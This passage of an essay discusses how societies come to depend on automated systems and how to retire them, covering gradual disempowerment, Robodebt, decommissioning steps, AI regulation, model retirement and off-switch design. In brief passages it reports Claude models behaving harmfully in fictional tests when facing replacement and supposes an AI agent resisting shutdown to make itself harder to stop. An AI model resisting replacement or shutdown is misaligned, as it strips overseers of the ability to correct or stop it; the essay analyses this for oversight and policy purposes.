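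OpenAI had built these agents and was still running them, so neither incident shows a system outlasting its makers. The company could also do without the agents. It mainly lacked timely knowledge of what they were doing. An operator who had inherited such agents without the people who built them would probably have taken longer to trace the activity.

### Institutions that stop needing people

The hospital is in difficulty because people depend on a system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines the reverse case, where institutions depend on people. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. If AI could do that work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want.

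In the United States, pay for work has stayed at about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies grow and sell coffee because people have wages to spend on it. If AI replaced most workers and nothing replaced their wages, people would have less money to spend, and companies would earn less by making things for them. The firms that gained from the change could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder to reverse.

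Citizens could lose influence over their government in a similar way if it came to rely less on taxing their wages. Suppose a state raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half its workers went on strike for a year, it would lose about £40 billion. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supplied £95 billion and taxes on wages only £5 billion, the same strike would cost it about £2.5 billion. Everyone would still have a vote, but the government would lose much less money by ignoring the strikers.

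None of this requires an AI system to seek power or even malfunction. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version in which people become richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. This loss of control would be particularly hard to notice because most people's lives would be improving. In the more extreme version, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

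Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the reply that new technology has usually made people better off. They answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to decide what to calculate. They also point out that even terrible governments have needed people, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs, a limit that AI might remove.

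Their mechanism is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, nobody has seen a society whose institutions don't need human work. Oil states offer an imperfect comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after studying countries over much longer periods. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but gives little reason to think it inevitable.

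*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a similar account with more emphasis on competition. In this account, people give up control through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. As more companies hand decisions to AI, business speeds up until only AI can keep pace. People forget how to do the work themselves, and switching the AI off becomes as disruptive as switching off a power grid. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI might lose to one that has it.

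This is a forecast, and the power grid is only a comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues give better present-day evidence when they discuss cyberattacks. They note that operators of essential services sometimes leave known security flaws unrepaired for years, either because they can't interrupt the service long enough to install a repair or because the software's developer has gone out of business. The software does nothing to keep itself in use, but these operators can't do without it even briefly.

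Sienicki and Sienicki add that an AI-mediated process can continue because institutions depend on it, even if no single copy of a model runs continuously. In the hospital, the supplier might replace the bed model every year and train each new one on the previous one's decisions. The preference for short stays could then last for decades.

People also tend to learn about such problems when they have become hard to fix. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss this as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but struggle to foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. The hospital could easily have kept its coordinators in the program's first year, but nobody had a reason to yet.

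### Whether people would correct these systems in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that businesses have good reason to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They also expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, and people to spend more and more of their work supervising it. Self-driving cars give their view some support. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later, though the business was also losing a lot of money.

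Competition corrects bad systems best when the organisation that uses them pays for their mistakes, as Knight Capital did, unlike the Post Office. The hospital doesn't pay when an 85-year-old waits too long, and a patient in an ambulance can't easily choose another hospital. Competition can also either encourage or discourage careful human oversight, which prevents mistakes but costs money.

Governments can make companies pay for harm to others and can regulate dangerous systems directly. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear power all developed safety rules and institutions to enforce them. But they argue that this shows only that institutions can adapt, and that institutions may improve and still fall behind. US agencies' mixed record of modernising old software gives some support to both sides.

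People have also depended on machines for a long time, mostly to their benefit. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as the number of important things people can do without thinking increases. Kevin Kelly makes much the same point by comparing computers to printing. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, goes further by arguing that tighter control over details can mean less control over the result, which he calls the control paradox. For example, managers may supervise researchers so closely that the researchers can't solve the problem they were hired to solve.

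These are good reasons not to count every case of dependence as a loss of control. A hospital that returned to finding every bed by telephone might have more control over each decision but treat fewer patients. Dependence is harmful in a narrower set of cases, where a system applies a rule that people want to change but they can't do without the system long enough to change the rule safely. Nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are.

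Chin and colleagues argue that imperfect influence over a system is worth distinguishing from none. A hospital with twelve coordinators never had perfect control over its beds, but it could have changed the rule about short stays in an afternoon. Chin and colleagues are answering critics who think the idea of losing control is mistaken. They cite Lee (2021), who argues that people never had control, and Watson and Brezovec (2025), who think outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never command it.

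The weak form of premise 6 therefore seems true of particular systems, often for years. Whether it could become true of a whole society depends on the more speculative claims about AI replacing human work. The hospital's program has no aims, so it won't resist a change, but people may. Surgeons whose operations run on time because of the short-stay rule may defend it, much as the officers in Dhaka defended their monitoring centre, and the head of operations would have to persuade them.

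Because the program doesn't resist, correcting it is much easier than correcting a hostile system would be. She could announce the change a year ahead, hire the coordinators and have them practise on quiet Sundays. Meanwhile, the program would keep assigning beds and do nothing to prevent its replacement. An AI agent that resisted shutdown could use that year to make itself harder to stop.

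## How to retire a system, and how to build one that can be retired

Public bodies do switch off automated systems, including some that their own staff couldn't explain. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, counted 61 that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Of these, 31 had been in use, nine had reached a trial, and three were still in development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, which authorities may have adopted before anyone used the technology. Most cancellations had several causes:

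| Reason for cancelling or pausing | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it | 24 |
| Somebody took legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official review criticised it | 12 |

The most common reason to retire a system is that it isn't helping, and people can recognize this with little knowledge of how the system works. A police chief, for example, can see that a crime forecast isn't helping his officers without being able to read its code.

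*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that people had campaigned to end. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, mostly by their own choice. When a court or regulator had to force the decision, it usually took years. In Arkansas, a program cut disabled people's home care hours, and nobody in the state government could tell one recipient why. Ending the program took three years and a court ruling. In Idaho, lawyers for people in a similar position spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

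An official who is afraid to alter a program he doesn't understand will also struggle to defend its decisions to a judge, so a program's opacity can help people who want to end it. When the program in Arkansas ended, officials had to find human assessors in a hurry because nobody had planned for that. Johnson and colleagues found that chatbots and other stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than programs a bureaucracy had come to rely on.

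Neither study can show how often harmful systems end. Redden and colleagues found cancellations by asking experts and searching the press, while Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented campaigns, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. A system that nobody challenged would appear in neither study. There may be many such systems, since people often don't know a program is being used to judge them. Pittsburgh tried out a policing program for over a year before the public heard of it.

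### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was fairly easy to understand and could have been stopped at any time, but it ran for more than four years. It checked whether people had been overpaid benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures, so the scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the program would calculate that she had been overpaid A$200 in each fortnight on the benefit. She would get a demand for A$2,600 that she didn't owe.

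Officials had good evidence of this problem before they began. In 2014 the Department of Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of debts it calculated by averaging differed from the manual figure, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, advised that the method might not comply with that law, but a pilot still started in April 2015.

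By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints about the scheme. A tribunal ruled in March that averaging was unlawful, but Human Services neither appealed nor changed its method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme. The Royal Commission found that officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then sent it with a false explanation. In 2018 Social Services paid a law firm for a draft opinion on averaging, but never had it finalised.

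Two women finally forced a decision by suing in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first woman's debt five days after she filed, then tried to avoid a ruling on the averaging method. In March, government lawyers advised in a draft that she had a good chance of winning and that the department should get a more senior opinion. The department took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for one. His opinion arrived on 24 September, reached the responsible minister on 29 October, and led to an instruction to stop on 8 November.

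That instruction stopped the averaging but left the debts in place. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary. The government settled a class action by agreeing to repay more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. It later agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

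The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including one for a body to audit automated decisions. It also referred six people for investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since published a 445-page report on them, according to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*.

Ministers and department heads changed several times while Robodebt ran, so it outlasted some of the people responsible for it. A new head of Human Services asked her chief lawyer more than once whether Robodebt was lawful, and the lawyer assured her that it was. People in the two departments still had the knowledge she needed, but it didn't reach her. Better documentation wouldn't have solved this, because the crucial document was a legal opinion that officials preferred not to circulate.

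### Taking a system out of service

A minister could stop Robodebt's averaging with one instruction because nobody's income depended on it. Retiring a system that people rely on takes longer. Suppose a council wants to retire a 25-year-old program that issues free bus passes to 200,000 people on low incomes.

Its staff would start with an inventory of the program's servers, code, accounts, contracts and copies of data. If they don't understand the program well, they may not know what belongs to it. A nightly script on the same server might print the passes, or do something for the libraries.

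They would then look for everyone who depends on the program. A year of access logs will show most of the other programs that read its files, but not a food bank that accepts a bus pass as proof of low income. The council can find the food bank only by asking around or by announcing the closure early enough for it to object.

Engineers can find some of the remaining dependants with a trial shutdown, or "scream test", in which they turn the system off, wait for complaints, and turn it back on if necessary. A one-week trial will catch any program that reads the files daily or weekly, but it has about a 23 per cent chance of catching a monthly job and a 2 per cent chance of catching an annual one. The council would do better to run several short trials, including one at the start of the school year, when many families apply. It must also be sure that it can restart the program, which is hard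 to know if nobody has done so in years.

If there is a replacement, the next step is to run it alongside the old program. If the two agree on 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the council can be about 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000. But among 200,000 people, that could still mean nearly 200 different decisions. When they disagree and nobody knows why the old program decided as it did, someone has to investigate the applicant's circumstances to find out which is right.

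After the final shutdown, the council should remove the program's passwords and its permissions on other systems. Otherwise a thief could use an account that nobody is watching. On an opaque system, staff may not know whether an account called "batch7" belongs to the bus passes or to the payroll. They can suspend it before deleting it, as a smaller trial shutdown. If an AI agent ran part of the service, staff would also have to look for accounts it had opened and other programs it had started.

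Disposing of the data takes more care than disposing of the machines. The council should delete what it no longer needs, but people who were wrongly refused a pass can't appeal if their records are gone. Australia could cancel its averaged debts only because it could identify them. A trained model can also retain patterns from data that its owner has deleted. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy these models as well as the data. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent.

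Someone also has to decide what happens to the decisions the system has already made. Most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied left them in place, so applicants rejected by a discarded program stayed rejected. British exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they withdrew all the A-level grades that a formula had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead.

### Making new systems easier to retire

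Most of this work is easier if somebody plans for it before the system goes into use. The simplest measure is to give every system a named owner with the authority to stop it, and a named successor who takes over when the owner leaves. This takes little more than keeping a register up to date. Robodebt had no such person, since one department ran it and another was responsible for the law. But owners usually get credit for a system's success, and may be the last to admit that it should be retired. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, which would at least let outsiders find out whom to ask.

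A system's legal or technical permission to operate can also be set to expire unless someone renews it. Its supporters then have to act to keep it, instead of its opponents having to act to end it, as is normal. But renewal easily becomes routine. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI demand business records, was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it and finally let it lapse in March 2020. If a system is reviewed every three years and each review has a 10 per cent chance of ending it, it will last 30 years on average.

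A lapse could also cut off people's pensions because a clerk missed a deadline. A designer can reduce this danger by choosing what lapses. If a benefits program lost only its permission to refuse claims and recover debts, payments would continue while officials argued about the renewal. The government might overpay some people for a while, but that is usually easier to fix than leaving them without money.

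Customers who worry that a supplier will go bankrupt can require the supplier to deposit its code and documentation with a third party, which is called software escrow. For a trained model, the deposit would also have to include the parameters and the training data. Deposits are often incomplete or out of date, so a customer should occasionally pay an outsider to build a working copy from the deposit. Even a complete deposit contains little of the knowledge that Naur thought programmers keep in their heads. Notes explaining the reason for each odd rule would make it much more useful.

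Regular shutdown drills can stop dependence from growing unnoticed. Engineers at Google had come to treat Chubby, an internal service that coordinates other programs, as though it could never fail. According to *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google began switching it off in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. Teams that had relied on it too heavily found out quickly and had to fix their programs. Each drill causes some disruption, however, and a hospital can't accept as much as a software company. Managers are therefore tempted to hold drills when little is happening, but those drills are less informative.

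A drill is of limited use if people have no other way to do the work. The Netherlands had a fallback for its elections. In 2006 about 90 per cent of Dutch voters used voting computers, but activists showed that year how to tamper with them, and by 2008 the government had returned to paper ballots and red pencils. Officials still knew how to run a paper election, and voters needed almost no instruction. Keeping such a fallback for daily work is much more expensive, because staff have to practise a slower method. That practice seems unnecessary until they need it, so a finance director looking for savings will probably cut it first.

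### What current rules require

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, calls on organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, keep an inventory of their systems, and make someone responsible for deactivating any that behave in unintended ways. NIST's companion playbook advises against deleting models indiscriminately, since investigators may need them later. The framework is voluntary and leaves the specific steps to each organisation.

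The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, but the main ones do not yet apply. The Act will require designers to let the people overseeing such a system stop it safely, for example with a stop button. Providers must keep technical documents for ten years and correct, disable or withdraw systems that break the rules. Member states must also arrange for the documents to remain available if a provider goes bankrupt, a rare legal provision for the disappearance of a system's maker.

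However, the Act as passed in 2024 exempts most high-risk systems that were already in use, unless their operators significantly change the design. Public authorities' systems must still comply, but by a later deadline. The exemption spares companies the expense of making old systems comply, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those systems.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI that didn't meet minimum safeguards within a year, though agencies can grant themselves waivers. Like the European stop button, this rule covers whether an agency may or must stop a system, with much less on how people who depend on it would manage afterwards.

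### Systems inherited from a fallen government

López Rodriguez proposes three rules for countries emerging from authoritarian government. State systems from the authoritarian period would lapse after a fixed time unless the legislature re-enacted them following public debate. An independent authority would take custody of the old regime's political data, as in Germany after the fall of the Stasi, and officials could not use that data in any decision about rights or benefits. New systems could not use the old data or models either.

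He expects the rule on lapsing to force disclosure, because a legislature cannot re-enact "what no one can describe". This seems optimistic, because legislatures often approve things that few of their members could describe. If officials couldn't explain a payment system, most members would still vote to keep it rather than stop people's pensions. The rule would do more good if it required officials to list each system's functions and let the legislature vote on each one separately. Even then, a government with a majority could keep whatever it found useful, as Bangladesh's did with its monitoring centre.

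Poor countries may have no other way to pay people or check who they are. López Rodriguez answers this objection by saying that a legislature could keep the payment system while the custodian removed the political profiles. That works only if the payment system and the profiles are separate. A benefits list that leaves out the old regime's opponents is itself a political record, and the new government can't pay anyone without it.

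The government could register everyone again. At 15 minutes a household, six million households would take 1.5 million hours, or about a year's work for 900 clerks. Most states could afford that. In the meantime, officials could use the old list to pay people but never to refuse them. People missing from the list would still have to apply, and some would remain afraid to.

The ban on reusing old models is harder to enforce when a private company owns them. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that forecast where crimes would happen, its maker changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. SoundThinking, a larger supplier, bought some of Geolitica's technology in 2023. A new government can forbid its officials to use a product, but the company can offer them a similar one under another name.

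### Retiring AI models

Companies replace AI models every few months, so they have had more practice at retiring systems than most governments. OpenAI still misjudged the retirement of GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users complained that they had lost a companion or a way of working, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users petitioned against the withdrawal, but OpenAI went ahead.

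Most users had moved to newer models by then, but the 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users who had not were still several hundred thousand people. Their attachment is a kind of dependence that no one could explain from an inventory or access log. Even if OpenAI offered them a model that scored better on every test, they would say it wasn't the same. Meanwhile, families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. Users' resistance to losing a system is therefore poor evidence that it's good for them.

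A company may have adjusted hundreds of instructions until one model sorted its customers' complaints correctly, and no one can guarantee that a replacement will sort every complaint the same way. The company needs time to run both models, so developers have good reason to announce withdrawal dates well in advance.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. One reason it gave was that some Claude models had behaved harmfully in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. A model that expects its makers to preserve it might have less reason to resist replacement, though this is mostly untested. Anthropic also cited as reasons users who value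 particular models, research on old models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

Preserving a model makes its retirement easier to reverse, and therefore less risky. But a stored model is not fully decommissioned, since anyone who obtains the parameters can run it. Anthropic's promise also holds only while the company exists. If it failed, its old models would presumably be among the assets that a buyer or a court had to deal with. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download can stop supporting the model but cannot retire it.

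### Who should hold the off-switch

An easy off-switch protects people from being bound by the decisions of a maker who has gone, but anyone who gains control of the switch can use it too. If a reforming government builds a system that automatically publishes every public contract, a corrupt successor would want to switch it off. An attacker might also find it easier to stop a power company's control system through its emergency procedure than to break into each power station. Because of this risk, some developers of blockchain programs leave out the switch.

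Designers can divide the switch among several people. Suppose each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting hold of any one key. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Who must agree to stop the system | Chance that the keyholders can't stop it | Chance that an attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 5% |
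| Any one of five | 0.001% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 41% | 0.00003% |

Requiring any three of five keyholders is better than relying on a single one on both counts. But the chances may not be independent, especially when the threat is a new ruler, who could dismiss all five at once and appoint his friends. The keyholders would have to be people or bodies he can't easily replace, such as judges, opposition politicians or a foreign institution. They could also block an honest government from ending the system.

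It also helps to have separate rules for pausing a system and stopping it permanently. One duty officer could be allowed to pause it for 48 hours, after which it would restart unless three keyholders agreed to keep it off. Forty-eight hours is long enough to contain many accidents, and an attacker who stole the officer's key could do only limited damage, provided he couldn't use it repeatedly.

How easy a system should be to stop and restart depends on what happens to people while it is off. Nobody goes hungry if a debt collection program or a camera network is off for a week, so a single official or judge should be able to stop it, and restarting it should need wider agreement. A pension system or a public record of government contracts should be harder to stop and easy to restart. Many systems contain both kinds of function. Ecuador's camera network, for example, served ambulance crews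 and the intelligence agency at the same time. Designers of such systems would need to give each function its own switch, which is fairly easy at the start but may be nearly impossible once nobody can tell which code does what.
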